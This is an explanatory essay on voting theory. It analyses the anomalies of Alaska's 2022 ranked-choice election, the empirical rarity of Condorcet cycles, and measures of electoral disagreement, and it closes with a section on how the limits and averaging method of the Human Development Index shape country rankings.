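This requires between 5,164 and 8,407 voters who ranked only Palin to switch to Peltola. With fewer, Palin would not fall below Begich, and with more, Peltola would catch Begich in the final round. If the switchers had all ranked Begich second, each would have taken a vote from him in the final round as well as adding one to Peltola, and Peltola would have beaten him.

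The second case concerns people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last. If 6,000 of them had stayed at home, Palin would have had 52,973 first places and been eliminated. Begich would then have received the other 28,049 ballots of this type and beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451. This is a no-show paradox, because these 6,000 people helped to elect their last choice by voting, when abstaining would have elected their second.

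They could also have elected Begich by voting insincerely. If just 2,582 of them had ranked him above Palin, he would have passed her in the first round and gone on to win.

The same three candidates ran again in November 2022, with a fourth who received less than 2% of the vote. According to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023), Palin again received about 5,000 more first-choice votes than Begich, and there was little sign that Republican voters had changed tactics since August. Peltola had gained enough support to beat both Palin and Begich head to head, and none of August's anomalies recurred.

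### Was Palin a spoiler?

A spoiler is commonly defined as a losing candidate whose removal changes the winner. Without Palin, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 on the August ballots, so Palin was a spoiler by this definition. Begich was not, because Peltola would still have beaten Palin without him. Palin would have lost to either rival head to head, but her presence determined which of them won, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

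The test assumes that people would have ranked the other two candidates the same way if Palin had not run. It also has to leave out the 21,272 voters who ranked only her, a group larger than Begich's margin of 8,408 votes. If all of them had voted in a two-way race, Peltola would have needed about 70% of their votes to win, but 90% of the Palin supporters who gave a second choice chose Begich. Some of the voters who ranked only Palin might have stayed at home, which would not have helped Peltola. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that Begich would have won if Palin had not run, although a campaign without her could have changed opinions of both remaining candidates.

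### How unusual was Alaska?

The 2023 study by Graham-Squire and McCune covers 182 American instant-runoff elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. One had no Condorcet winner. Of the other 181, only two failed to elect the Condorcet winner: Alaska's and the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Three of the 182 had a spoiler. In three, the winner could have lost by moving up on some ballots, and in two, a loser could have won by moving down on some. The software they used could have missed other monotonicity failures like these. Only Alaska's election had a no-show paradox. Including elections with a first-round majority would lower all these rates, because such failures can't occur in them.

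The results of different voting methods differed more in Burlington than in Alaska. Plurality would have elected Kurt Wright, instant-runoff voting elected Bob Kiss, and Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner. The city later repealed instant-runoff voting.

The largest recent comparison is in *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026), which proposes a new voting method and tests it on existing ballots.

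| Contests | Number | With a Condorcet winner | Average number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 536 (99.63%) | 70,794 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.69%) | 5,125 |
| Australian elections | 328 | 328 (100%) | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.62%) | 33 |

The American figures include 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. The average of 33 voters covers only online polls that had a Condorcet winner. Sources disagree slightly about Australia. Foley and Maskin (2025) report in *Condorcet Voting* that one mayoral race in New South Wales had no Condorcet winner.

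Both American exceptions were true cycles, and both were close. In a 2021 council race in Minneapolis with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked them the other way, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In the other cycle, from a 2022 school board race in Oakland, the smallest margin was 46 votes.

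Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats, so parties could run more than one candidate and the ballots differ from those in a race for one office. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) covers 1,171 ranked elections, mainly multi-seat ones. Thirteen had no Condorcet winner. In another 52, instant-runoff voting did not select the Condorcet winner, no matter how many rankings per ballot it counted. Those 52 are 4.5% of the elections with a Condorcet winner, about four times the American rate.

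Surveys allow a similar check in countries that don't use ranked ballots. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, turned survey respondents' ratings of parties and candidates into rankings for 253 elections in 59 countries. Only one election, Peru's presidential election of 2011, had a cycle that left it without a winner. Even there, about 70% of random resamples of the respondents had no such cycle. Across all the elections, 5 of 8,099 sets of three options formed a cycle.

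### Random ballots as a comparison

Theorists often estimate the frequency of cycles by assuming that each voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. For three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%.

The proportion rises as the electorate grows. In a very large electorate, A beats B half the time and beats C half the time. A voter who ranks A first helps A in both contests, which gives the two margins a correlation of 1/3. A therefore beats both with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30.4%, compared with 25% if the results were independent. Any of the three options could be the Condorcet winner, so the chance that there is one is three times 30.4%, or about 91.2%. The remaining 8.8% of cases are cycles. The same calculation gives no Condorcet winner in about 25% of cases with five options and 45%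 with nine.

The American elections had five candidates on average, so a rate of 0.4% is far below what random ballots would produce. But McCune and Wilson describe random ballots as close to a worst case, because they make every pairwise contest nearly even. In an electorate the size of Alaska's, random complete rankings would typically produce margins of around 430 votes, while the smallest pairwise margin on the real ballots was 5,240.

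Voters' opinions also have a pattern that random rankings lack. Barbaro and Kurella suspect that cycles are scarce because ideology makes many profiles nearly single-peaked. In their data, voters rated a party almost half a point lower, on an 11-point scale, for each step between themselves and the party on a left–right scale. They could not test the explanation directly because there were too few cycles to compare.

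### Ties and small electorates

The online polls look much more like the random model, with no Condorcet winner in 26% of them. Some of these polls may have had a tie rather than a cycle, because if two options beat everything else and tie with each other, neither is a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić do not report how many polls were of each kind.

Ties are far more likely in small groups. If 32 people are each equally likely to favour either of two options, they split 16–16 about 14% of the time. With 70,000 people, the chance of an exact tie is about 0.3%. When ballots are incomplete, even an odd number of voters can tie, because some may not compare both options. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that, under every voting rule it examined, elections without a strict Condorcet winner produced tied winners at least three times as often as elections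 in general.

Accidental results are also more common in small electorates. Rosenman and Liang (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*, repeatedly drew random samples from the Alaska ballots and ran an instant-runoff count on each. In samples of fewer than about 50 ballots, Begich won most often, because chance often eliminated Palin first. Peltola became the most frequent winner only in larger samples. A poll of 33 people can therefore give a poor picture of how often majorities would cycle in any wider population they are drawn from, though a cycle among the 33 is still a real problem for them.

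The polls also had more options, nine on average among those with a Condorcet winner, and many polls probably concerned questions with no obvious left–right order. Any of these differences could contribute to the contrast with public elections, and the published figures can't separate their effects.

### Should first choices carry extra weight?

Defenders of instant-runoff voting can accept all the Alaska arithmetic and still think Peltola was the right winner. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes broad support, which counts every voter who prefers one candidate to another, from core support, which leaves out voters who prefer some other major candidate to both. The reasoning is that those voters should have no say between the two, much as members of one party usually have no vote in another's primary. Two of the paper's four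 authors work for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting.

On this view, Peltola's supporters should not choose between the two Republicans, and Palin's supporters should not choose between Begich and Peltola. Begich then loses to Peltola by 75,799 to 53,810 and to Palin by 58,973 to 53,810. Because he is a minor candidate, his supporters may still help choose between the other two. Hyman and colleagues note that 79% of his voters named a second choice, compared with 69% of Peltola's and 64% of Palin's.

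They prove that instant-runoff voting is the only rule that meets their criterion. The proof also exposes a weakness in the criterion, which uses the final ranking to decide who counts as major. Begich was minor because he had 5,163 fewer first-place votes than Palin. With a slightly different result, Palin would have been the minor candidate, and her supporters would have gained the right to choose between Begich and Peltola. It is hard to see how a principle about freedom of association could depend on that margin. The comparison with primaries is also strained, because the winner was to represent the whole state and not a party.

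A simpler defence is that first choices may indicate how strongly voters feel, and Begich had the fewest. But a ranking cannot show whether the 47,407 people who ranked Peltola first and Begich second thought he was nearly as good as Peltola or barely tolerable.

Foley and Maskin argue for electing the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, mainly because a majority's preference should prevail and because a compromise candidate is better than either of two extremes. The first reason needs qualifying in Alaska, because the 87,859 voters who preferred Begich to Peltola were a majority of those who expressed a preference between the two, but only 46.6% of all voters. Those who preferred Peltola to Palin were also less than half of all voters.

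Critics also worry that people would vote tactically. Peltola's supporters could have tried to defeat Begich by ranking him below Palin. If enough did, Palin would beat Begich and create a cycle, and the result would depend on the rule for resolving it. One such rule, minimax, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. On the August ballots, it would still elect Begich if up to 21,419 of Peltola's supporters tried this, and Palin if more did, so the tactic could never elect Peltola.

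The Borda score is more vulnerable to strategic voting. If unranked candidates receive no points, 18,360 of Peltola's supporters could have made her the winner by leaving Begich off their ballots. If unranked candidates receive half a point, no number of her supporters could have made her win this way, and if all 47,407 who ranked Begich second had tried it, Palin would have won. Both ways of scoring unranked candidates give the same order on the ballots as cast.

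Under another rule, people might have cast different ballots, and different candidates might have run. Foley and Maskin argue that centrist candidates have little chance under plurality or instant-runoff voting in a polarised state. If they therefore choose not to run, the low rate at which Condorcet winners lose understates the problem, because the ballots include only candidates who ran.

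## Two electorates with the same averages and different conflicts

Alaska's official results were not enough to show that Begich would have beaten Peltola. A table of pairwise totals would have shown it, and pairwise majority, Kemeny's rule and the Borda score need only such a table. But two electorates can have identical pairwise totals and disagree in different ways. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two such populations, one mixed and one divided.

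| Ranking | Mixed population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A C B | 1/6 | 0 |
| B A C | 1/6 | 0 |
| B C A | 1/6 | 0 |
| C A B | 1/6 | 0 |
| C B A | 1/6 | 1/2 |

In the mixed population, three of the six rankings put A above B and three put B above A, and the other two pairs split the same way. In the divided population, the two camps disagree on every pair. Every pairwise total is therefore 50% in both populations. A rule that uses only these totals must give both populations the same result, and if it treats the options alike, that result is a three-way tie. The totals don't show that one population is split into two camps. If a member of the divided population prefers A to B, we know that person's whole ranking, while in the mixed population three rankings would still be possible.

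The totals match because opposite rankings cancel. A voter with A B C and a voter with C B A disagree about every pair of options, so together they add one vote to each side. The divided population consists entirely of voters with these two rankings, in equal numbers. The mixed population also contains equal numbers of voters with A C B and B C A, and with B A C and C A B, which are opposites too. If 500 people with A B C and 500 with C B A joined the five voters of the earlier example, every margin would stay the same. Pairwise majority would still give A B C and the Borda score B A C, although 1,000 of the 1,005 voters would belong to two opposing camps.

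Plurality does distinguish the two populations, because in the divided one A and C each have half the first places and B has none. But it would give the same totals if half the voters ranked A C B and half C A B, even though B would then be everyone's last choice instead of everyone's second.

### From 119 numbers to an order

With five options there are 120 possible rankings. A profile gives the share of voters behind each ranking, and since the shares add up to one, 119 of them can vary freely. The pairwise totals are ten numbers, one for each pair of options. The five Borda scores have a fixed sum, so only four can vary freely, and the final ranking keeps only the order of the options.

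| What remains | Three options | Five options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 5 | 119 | 3,628,799 |
| Pairwise totals | 3 | 10 | 45 |
| Borda scores | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Order | one of 6 | one of 120 | one of 3,628,800 |

*Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory* (Crisman and Orrison, 2015) uses algebra to find which parts of a profile survive each step. In its simplest example, three candidates receive 13, 4 and 7 votes. These totals are the sum of 8, 8 and 8, which reflects only the number of voters, and 5, −4 and −1, which gives the candidates' relative support. A profile of full rankings splits in a similar way, but into many more parts. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, so the profile has 120 independent components. The ten pairwise totals contain four components that determine the Borda scores and six that describe cycles. One more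 component reflects the number of voters, and the other 109 have no effect on any pairwise total. The mixed and divided populations, which rank three options, differ only in the part of their profiles that has no effect on pairwise totals.

That part can matter in real elections. *A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data* (Diaconis, 1989) divides 5,738 psychologists' rankings of five candidates into components of this kind. An American Mathematical Society column describes the result as evidence that psychologists don't get along with each other.

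### What scores can and cannot express

Going from ten numbers to four removes the cyclic part of the pairwise data. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives a way to calculate that part. If every margin were the difference between two options' scores, the margins around a loop, such as A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A, would add up to zero, because each score would be added once and subtracted once. If the total isn't zero, no set of scores can reproduce all the margins in the loop.

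In the five-voter example, three people rank A B C and two rank B C A. A leads B by one vote, B leads C by five, and C trails A by one. These margins sum to 1 + 5 − 1 = 5. Dividing the sum equally among the three comparisons gives the cyclic part, and scores can reproduce the remaining margins.

| Comparison | Margin | Part that scores can express | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
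| B over C | 5 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | −1 | −8/3 | 5/3 |
| Sum | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The cyclic part doesn't affect any option's score, because A gains 5/3 against B and loses 5/3 to C, and the gains and losses of B and C cancel in the same way. The scores whose differences best fit the margins, by squared error, are 2/3 for A, 4/3 for B and −2 for C. They give the order B A C, the same as the Borda score, and Jiang and colleagues prove that the two always agree when every voter has compared every pair. The Borda score can overrule a majority because it ignores the cyclic part. A leads B by one vote because the cyclic part favours A by 5/3, while the score difference favours B by only 2/3.

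This example has no majority cycle, since A beats both rivals. But the margins have a cyclic part whenever their sizes are inconsistent, even if their directions agree with a ranking. The cyclic part's share of the sum of squared margins, which Jiang and colleagues call the cyclicity ratio, is 25/81 here, or about 31%. For Condorcet's three voters, each margin around the loop is one vote, so the ratio is 100% and all the scores are equal.

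Jiang and colleagues applied the method to six films from a large set of Netflix ratings, comparing only ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. The ratio was 0.30 when they counted how many customers rated one film above another, and 0.77 when they averaged the differences in stars. Most of the inconsistency involved *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order depended on the method of calculation. They warn that such inconsistencies need not be errors, because a group with perfectly clear preferences can produce them. The inconsistencies may also affect only close comparisons. A group of gourmets might not rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza consistently, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but still clearly prefer the second three foods to the first three.

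A large cyclic part is a good reason to distrust a ranking, but people can still disagree when the cyclic part is small. In both the mixed and the divided population, every margin is zero, so the cyclic part is zero.

### Measuring disagreement

The agreement index is the average size of the pairwise margins, as shares of the electorate. It is 1 if everyone has the same ranking and 0 if every pair splits evenly. For the five voters, the margins are 20%, 100% and 20%, so the index is about 0.47. It is 0 for both the mixed and divided populations, and any other measure based only on pairwise totals would also be the same for both.

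An option's rank variance is the average squared distance between its position on each ballot and its average position. In the mixed population, each option is equally often first, second and third, so each has a variance of 2/3. In the divided population, A and C have a variance of 1 and B has a variance of 0, because everyone ranks B second. The three variances sum to 2 in both populations. Each ballot uses every position once, so the average ranks alone determine this sum. Rank variance can therefore show which options people disagree about, but its total adds no information beyond the Borda scores.

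Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, proposed another measure, divisiveness. For each rival of A, they subtract A's score among voters who prefer the rival from A's score among voters who prefer A. A's divisiveness is the average of these differences. In the mixed population, with Borda points per voter as the score, A averages 5/3 among voters who prefer it to B and 1/3 among the rest, a difference of 4/3. The difference for C is the same, so A's divisiveness is 4/3. In the divided population, divisiveness is 2 for A and C, the highest possible value, and 0 for B.

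Even random rankings produce considerable divisiveness, because people who prefer A to B also tend to rank A above other options. With *m* options, the divisiveness is (*m* + 1)/3 points out of a possible *m* − 1. This is two thirds of the maximum for three options and approaches one third for long lists. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower value, 1/(*m* − 1) of the maximum, which seems to count only the comparison between A and B that defines the two groups.

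Ouaguenouni and colleagues calculate all three measures for four profiles with 15 options. The profiles differ in where voters place option A, and the other 14 options are in random order.

| Position of A | Agreement index | Rank variance of A | Divisiveness of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position equally common | 0 | 18.67 | 5.33 |
| First for half, last for half | 0 | 49 | 14 |
| First for 5%, last for 95% | 0.12 | 9.31 | 14 |
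| First for 19%, last for 19%, eighth for the rest | 0 | 18.67 | 5.33 |

Rank variance and divisiveness disagree most when only 5% of voters put A first. Divisiveness is at its maximum of 14, as high as when the camps are equal, while rank variance is the lowest of the four. This happens because divisiveness ignores the sizes of the two groups. If we multiply each gap by the shares of voters on its two sides and add the results, keeping negative gaps negative, we get exactly the rank variance. In the third profile, this is 14 rivals × 14 points × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.31.

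Colley and colleagues therefore add a setting that controls how much group size matters. They illustrate it with ten voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | C A D F E B |
| 4 | B A D F E C |
| 5 | B E D F A C |

Without weights, B and C have the maximum divisiveness of 1, although nine of the ten voters put B first and C last. A and E, which split the group in half, have about 0.49. With full weight on group size, A and E have 0.41, while B and C drop to 0.36. The unweighted version is suited to finding strongly held minority views, and the weighted one to finding issues that could split the whole group.

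None of the three measures distinguishes the profile in which every position is equally common from the one in which most voters put A in the middle. Excess kurtosis does distinguish them, since it depends on how much of the spread comes from extreme positions, but it requires more information about the ballots.

### Fitting two rankings instead of one

*Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) measures an electorate's polarisation by comparing how well one ranking and two rankings can represent it. The best single ranking, which Kemeny's rule selects, contradicts an average of 1.5 of each voter's three pairwise preferences in both the mixed and the divided population. The measure then compares each voter with the closer of two chosen rankings. For the divided population, A B C and C B A fit everyone perfectly, so the average falls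 to 0. For the mixed population it falls only to 2/3, because four of the six types of voter still disagree with the closer ranking about one pair.

The polarisation index is this fall divided by 1.5. It is 1 for the divided population and 0.56 for the mixed one. With more options, two rankings represent a mixed population less well, so its index drops to 0.23 for eight options and 0.024 for 500.

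In *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to ballots on which people approve or reject each candidate. They split the voters into two like-minded groups and measure how much agreement increases. Agreement is difficult to measure with such ballots. If 60 voters each approve a different one of 60 candidates, no two voters support the same candidate. But an index that compares approvals with rejections gives an agreement of 0.97, because all but one voter reject each candidate.

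### Choices from three options

Ouaguenouni and colleagues derive formulas for rank variance and divisiveness that use only people's choices from sets of two and three options, so full rankings aren't needed. An option's position in a voter's ranking depends on how many rivals it beats. The variance of that number depends on the share of voters who prefer A to both B and C, which is the share who would choose A from the set of all three. Pairwise totals alone are not enough, because populations with the same totals can differ on both measures.

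When there are three options and voters split evenly on every pair, the variance of an option's rank is exactly twice its share of first choices. A's share is 1/3 in the mixed population and 1/2 in the divided one, so its rank variance is 2/3 in the first and 1 in the second.

Results for sets of three also omit some information about the profile. For any set size, Ouaguenouni and colleagues construct two profiles that give the same results for all sets up to that size but different results for some set with one more option. Excess kurtosis requires sets of five. The polarisation index based on Kemeny's rule falls outside their framework.

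Pairwise data is enough if we assume the right structure. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that each option has a fixed strength and that voters fill their ballots from the top, choosing each next option from those left with probability proportional to its strength. We could instead assume that all voters are single-peaked along a known line. But these assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose that every pair splits evenly. Under Plackett–Luce, all strengths must then be equal, which gives the mixed population. If voters are single-peaked along the line A, B, C, only those with the ranking A B C prefer A to B, so they make up half the electorate. Only those with the ranking C B A prefer C to B, so they make up the other half, which gives the divided population. An analyst who has only pairwise data and picks one of these models has therefore decided whether there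 are two camps before looking at the data.

Collecting the extra information takes more people or more effort from each. By Ouaguenouni and colleagues' formula, estimating every pairwise share among ten options to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 74,000 people answering one question each. Estimating the share of people who would choose each option from every set of three, with the same precision and confidence, takes about 230,000 people making two comparisons each. About 1,900 people would be enough if each ranked all ten options, which takes up to 22 comparisons.

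### Popular and divisive proposals in France and Brazil

Navarrete and colleagues looked for divisive policies during the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil. They took 120 proposals from the programmes of the 12 French candidates and 67 from those of six Brazilian candidates, and put them on two public websites without showing which candidate had made each one. Participants approved or rejected a few proposals at a time and then ranked the ones they had approved, although some Brazilian participants instead chose between two proposals. The researchers turned the answers into pairwise comparisons, treating each proposal a participant approved as preferred to each one they rejected. Fewer than 2,000 people took part in France and about 750 in Brazil.

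They measured a proposal's popularity by the share of comparisons it won. In France, the leading proposals included fully renewable energy by 2050, more staff for public hospitals and a higher minimum wage. In Brazil, they included a minimum wage with more purchasing power, a universal minimum income and investment in public health care.

The ranking by divisiveness was very different.

| Proposal | Rank by popularity | Divisiveness |
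|---|---|---|
| France: a constituent assembly to create a Sixth Republic | 11 of 120 | 53.6% |
| France: no French soldiers in Ukraine | 89 of 120 | 53.2% |
| France: French law above international law | 38 of 120 | 51.8% |
| Brazil: repeal of the public spending ceiling | 41 of 67 | 70.7% |
| Brazil: more privatisation | 52 of 67 | 67.8% |
| Brazil: investment in the armed forces | 67 of 67 | 67.3% |

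Popularity was a poor predictor of divisiveness, accounting for less than 3% of its variation in France and about 12% in Brazil. Navarrete and colleagues point out that two proposals can both rank in the middle for popularity when people are lukewarm about one and bitterly divided over the other. Privatisation divided participants in Brazil. It won 74.9% of its comparisons among those on the right, where it was the top priority, and 12% among those on the left.

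Proposals such as privatisation divide people along familiar lines. The general measure can also detect divisions that researchers did not ask about, because it does not require anyone to state their politics, age or sex. Of the groupings the researchers did ask about, left and right differed most. In Brazil, a proposal's score among people on the left did not predict its score among people on the right.

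If people had ranked all 120 French proposals at random, each would have a divisiveness of about 34%, so that is the baseline for judging 53.6%, which is still high. This baseline is approximate because participants compared only some of the proposals. The participants were volunteers, mostly male, highly educated and left-leaning; in France, 690 placed themselves on the left and 154 on the right. A more representative sample could change both rankings, so the study is better evidence that popularity and divisiveness can diverge than that these particular proposals divided either country.

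### Conflict or noise

Faliszewski and colleagues treat the mixed population as perfect diversity in their 2023 paper, while Colley and colleagues describe it as fully noisy. The same profile could come from six equally large groups with settled opinions, or from people who don't care and order the options at random. Asking everybody again would help tell these apart, because people with settled opinions would repeat their rankings, while those answering at random would do so only one time in six.

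Navarrete and colleagues could make a similar check because some participants saw the same pair of proposals more than once. These participants gave the same answer 79.2% of the time in France and 89.2% in Brazil. If everyone has a real preference and errors are independent, about 12% of French answers and 6% of Brazilian ones were errors. Errors at the French rate would turn a unanimous preference into a split of 88 to 12, so an even split suggests either real disagreement or widespread indifference about that pair. To tell which, we would need to know how consistently people answered that pair, since the average includes both easy and difficult choices.

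Another sign of real conflict is that people's answers predict one another. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. Independent random answers would produce this pattern only by chance. Divisiveness uses such connections, but it is sensitive to noise because it ignores the direction of each gap, so random gaps add up instead of cancelling. In the French data, the divisiveness ranking needed about 300,000 comparisons to become as stable as the popularity ranking was with 40,000. It also depended more on which proposals were included. Removing a single proposal left 87.7% of positions roughly the same in the popularity ranking, but 33.9% in the divisiveness ranking.

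Scores have the same problem as rankings. An option worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. If the 3s and 1s are inaccurate measurements of one quantity, the average is probably closer to the truth than any single score. But if they are benefits to different people, nobody receives 2, and more accurate measurement would not remove the difference.

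The spread of each option's scores still doesn't show whether people want different things. Suppose two groups of equal size rate options X and Y.

| Case | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | X 2, Y 2 | X 2, Y 2 |
| Generous and strict raters | X 3, Y 3 | X 1, Y 1 |
| Opposed preferences | X 3, Y 1 | X 1, Y 3 |

Both options average 2 in every case. When some raters are generous and others strict, each option's scores vary as much as they do when preferences are opposed, but nobody prefers either option. We can tell those two cases apart only if we know which ratings came from the same person.

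## The Human Development Index: weights and scales in a composite score

Averaging ratings makes sense only if one rater's points are worth the same as another's. This problem is more obvious in a composite index, because its inputs come in different units. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one number for each country. UNDP therefore has to decide how much income or schooling counts as much as an extra year of life expectancy.

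UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise in the world's index in 2025 at 0.001, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. According to Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026), Iceland leads the 193 countries and territories with 0.975 and South Sudan is last with 0.410. India rose from 0.699 to 0.700, which moved it from the "medium" category to "high".

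### From years and dollars to one number

UNDP gives each indicator a lower and an upper limit, and its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) list these limits and the reasons for them.

| Indicator | Lower limit | Upper limit | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | No country fell below 20 in the twentieth century; 85 is a realistic aim |
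| Expected schooling for children | 0 years | 18 years | Societies can exist without schools; 18 years usually means a master's degree |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years | 15 was the highest value projected for 2025 |
| National income per person | $100 | $75,000 | Official data miss much production in the poorest economies; income above $75,000 should not raise the index |

Income is in 2021 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. Each indicator becomes a score between 0 and 1 by the formula (value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit). For income, UNDP first takes the logarithm of the value and both limits. The education score is the ordinary average of the two schooling scores. The index is the geometric mean of the health, education and income scores, which is the cube root of their product.

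These limits also fit the new figures. Jagran Josh's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that India has a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 years of expected schooling, 7.3 years of average schooling and an income of $10,332. The health score is 52.5/65, or 0.808. The schooling scores are 0.722 and 0.487, which average 0.604. The income score is ln(10,332/100) / ln(75,000/100), or 0.701. The cube root of 0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701 is 0.699, and rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the difference from the published 0.700.

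Because the income score uses the logarithm of income, doubling a country's income adds 0.105 to its score, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. UNDP argues that income matters for what it enables people to do, and that each additional dollar adds less to that.

Countries can reach the same index in different ways. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Brunei and Kazakhstan share 60th place with 0.837. Brunei has the higher income per person ($75,827, against $30,989 in Kazakhstan), but adults in Kazakhstan have more schooling on average (12.5 years, against 9.3 in Brunei). Anyone who thinks schooling matters more than income would put Kazakhstan first, but the shared rank doesn't show that the countries' strengths differ.

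### From adding to multiplying

Through its 2009 report, UNDP used the arithmetic mean of the three scores. An arithmetic mean lets a good result make up fully for a bad one, which *Electre-Score* (Figueira, Greco and Roy, 2021) describes as typical of composite indicators. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gets 0.6, the same as a country with 0.6 on all three. The geometric mean, which UNDP adopted in 2010, gives the first country only 0.545.

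UNDP wanted a low score in one dimension to hold a country back even if it did well in the others. It also wanted a 1% fall in the health score to lower the index as much as a 1% fall in the education or income score. The geometric mean still lets a high score partly make up for a low one. If one score halves, another has to double to offset this, which is impossible for a country that already scores above 0.5 on the others.

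Within education, UNDP still adds the scores for adults' and children's schooling. Many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are trying hard to get every child into school, and UNDP thinks progress with children should fully offset adults' lack of schooling.

### Moving the ends of a scale

Suppose two countries have equal incomes, so their scores can differ only because of health and schooling. For simplicity, the example uses one measure of schooling, with limits of 0 and 15 years.

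| | Life expectancy | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70 years | 9 years |
| Country B | 55 years | 13 years |

The next table gives their combined scores under three sets of limits.

| Limits | A, arithmetic | B, arithmetic | A, geometric | B, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life 20–85, schooling 0–15 | 0.685 | 0.703 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Life 20–85, schooling 0–18 | 0.635 | 0.630 | 0.620 | 0.624 |
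| Life 25–85, schooling 0–15 | 0.675 | 0.683 | 0.671 | 0.658 |

Under the arithmetic mean, B leads with the original limits, but A leads once the upper limit for schooling rises to 18. The two dimensions have nominally equal weights in both cases, but the limits also affect how much each year counts. With a 65-year scale for life and a 15-year scale for schooling, a year of schooling is worth 65/15 = 4.3 years of life. B's four extra years of schooling are then worth 17.3 years of life, more than A's advantage of 15. With an 18-year scale for schooling, they are worth only 14.4.

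B stays ahead under the geometric mean after this change. Raising the upper limit from 15 to 18 multiplies every country's schooling score by 15/18, which lowers every country's geometric mean by the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged.

Changing the lower limit has a different effect, because it subtracts the same number of years from each country's life expectancy. With a lower limit of 20, A has 50 years above the limit and B has 35, a ratio of 1.43. With a limit of 25, they have 45 and 30, a ratio of 1.5. B's advantage in schooling is 13 to 9, a ratio of 1.44, so B ranks higher with a limit of 20 and A ranks higher with 25. UNDP used a lower limit of 25 before 2010. Historical evidence that no country's life expectancy fell below 20 makes 20 a sensible limit, but it doesn't show that a country with a life expectancy of 60 has twice as much health as one with 40.

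Even the choice of upper limits can affect rankings in the real index. Nine countries had incomes above the $75,000 limit in 2023, and a higher limit would start to distinguish between them. Since UNDP adds the two schooling scores, changing the upper limit for one also changes its weight relative to the other.

### When other countries set the scale

UNDP now fixes the limits of its scales in advance, so the order of two countries depends only on their own figures. Many other rankings set the worst observed value to 0 and the best to 1. UNDP's first Human Development Report, in 1990, treated life expectancy this way.

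Suppose the scales for A and B each run from the worst to the best value among three countries, and the score is the arithmetic mean of the two scaled values.

| Country C | Life scale | Schooling scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years of life, 11 of schooling | 40–70 | 9–13 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 60 years of life, 5 of schooling | 55–70 | 5–13 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A and B have the same values in both rows, and C comes last in both, but the order of A and B reverses. C's short lives stretch the life scale in the first row, which shrinks A's advantage there, and its poor schooling does the same to B's advantage in the second. A geometric mean would not prevent the reversal, because any country with the worst value on either scale would get zero overall, including A in the first row and B in the second.

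The same thing can happen when someone draws up a shortlist. *Add or multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014) gives an example with five candidates and four criteria, in which each result is divided by the best result on that criterion. Removing the bottom two candidates reverses the order of the other three. In another example, with the same data and stated weights, one of six candidates ranks anywhere from second place to last place, depending on which of four common methods is used to put the criteria on the same scale.

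Such choices don't always matter much. Tofallis compared a published ranking of 83 British business schools, which used standardised scores and an adjusted weight, with one obtained by multiplying the four raw figures together. Schools moved by less than one place on average. This is probably partly because the best schools did well on most of the criteria, and the method of combination matters only when the criteria disagree. One of the four figures was student satisfaction on a five-point scale, which has no natural zero, so numbering the points from 0 instead of 1 could change the ranking obtained by multiplication.

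Figueira and colleagues score options without putting the criteria on a common scale. A decision-maker describes some reference cases and assigns values to them. Each option then gets a range of scores, based on which reference cases it beats and which beat it. Adding or removing other options doesn't affect this range, but it does depend on the choice of reference cases.

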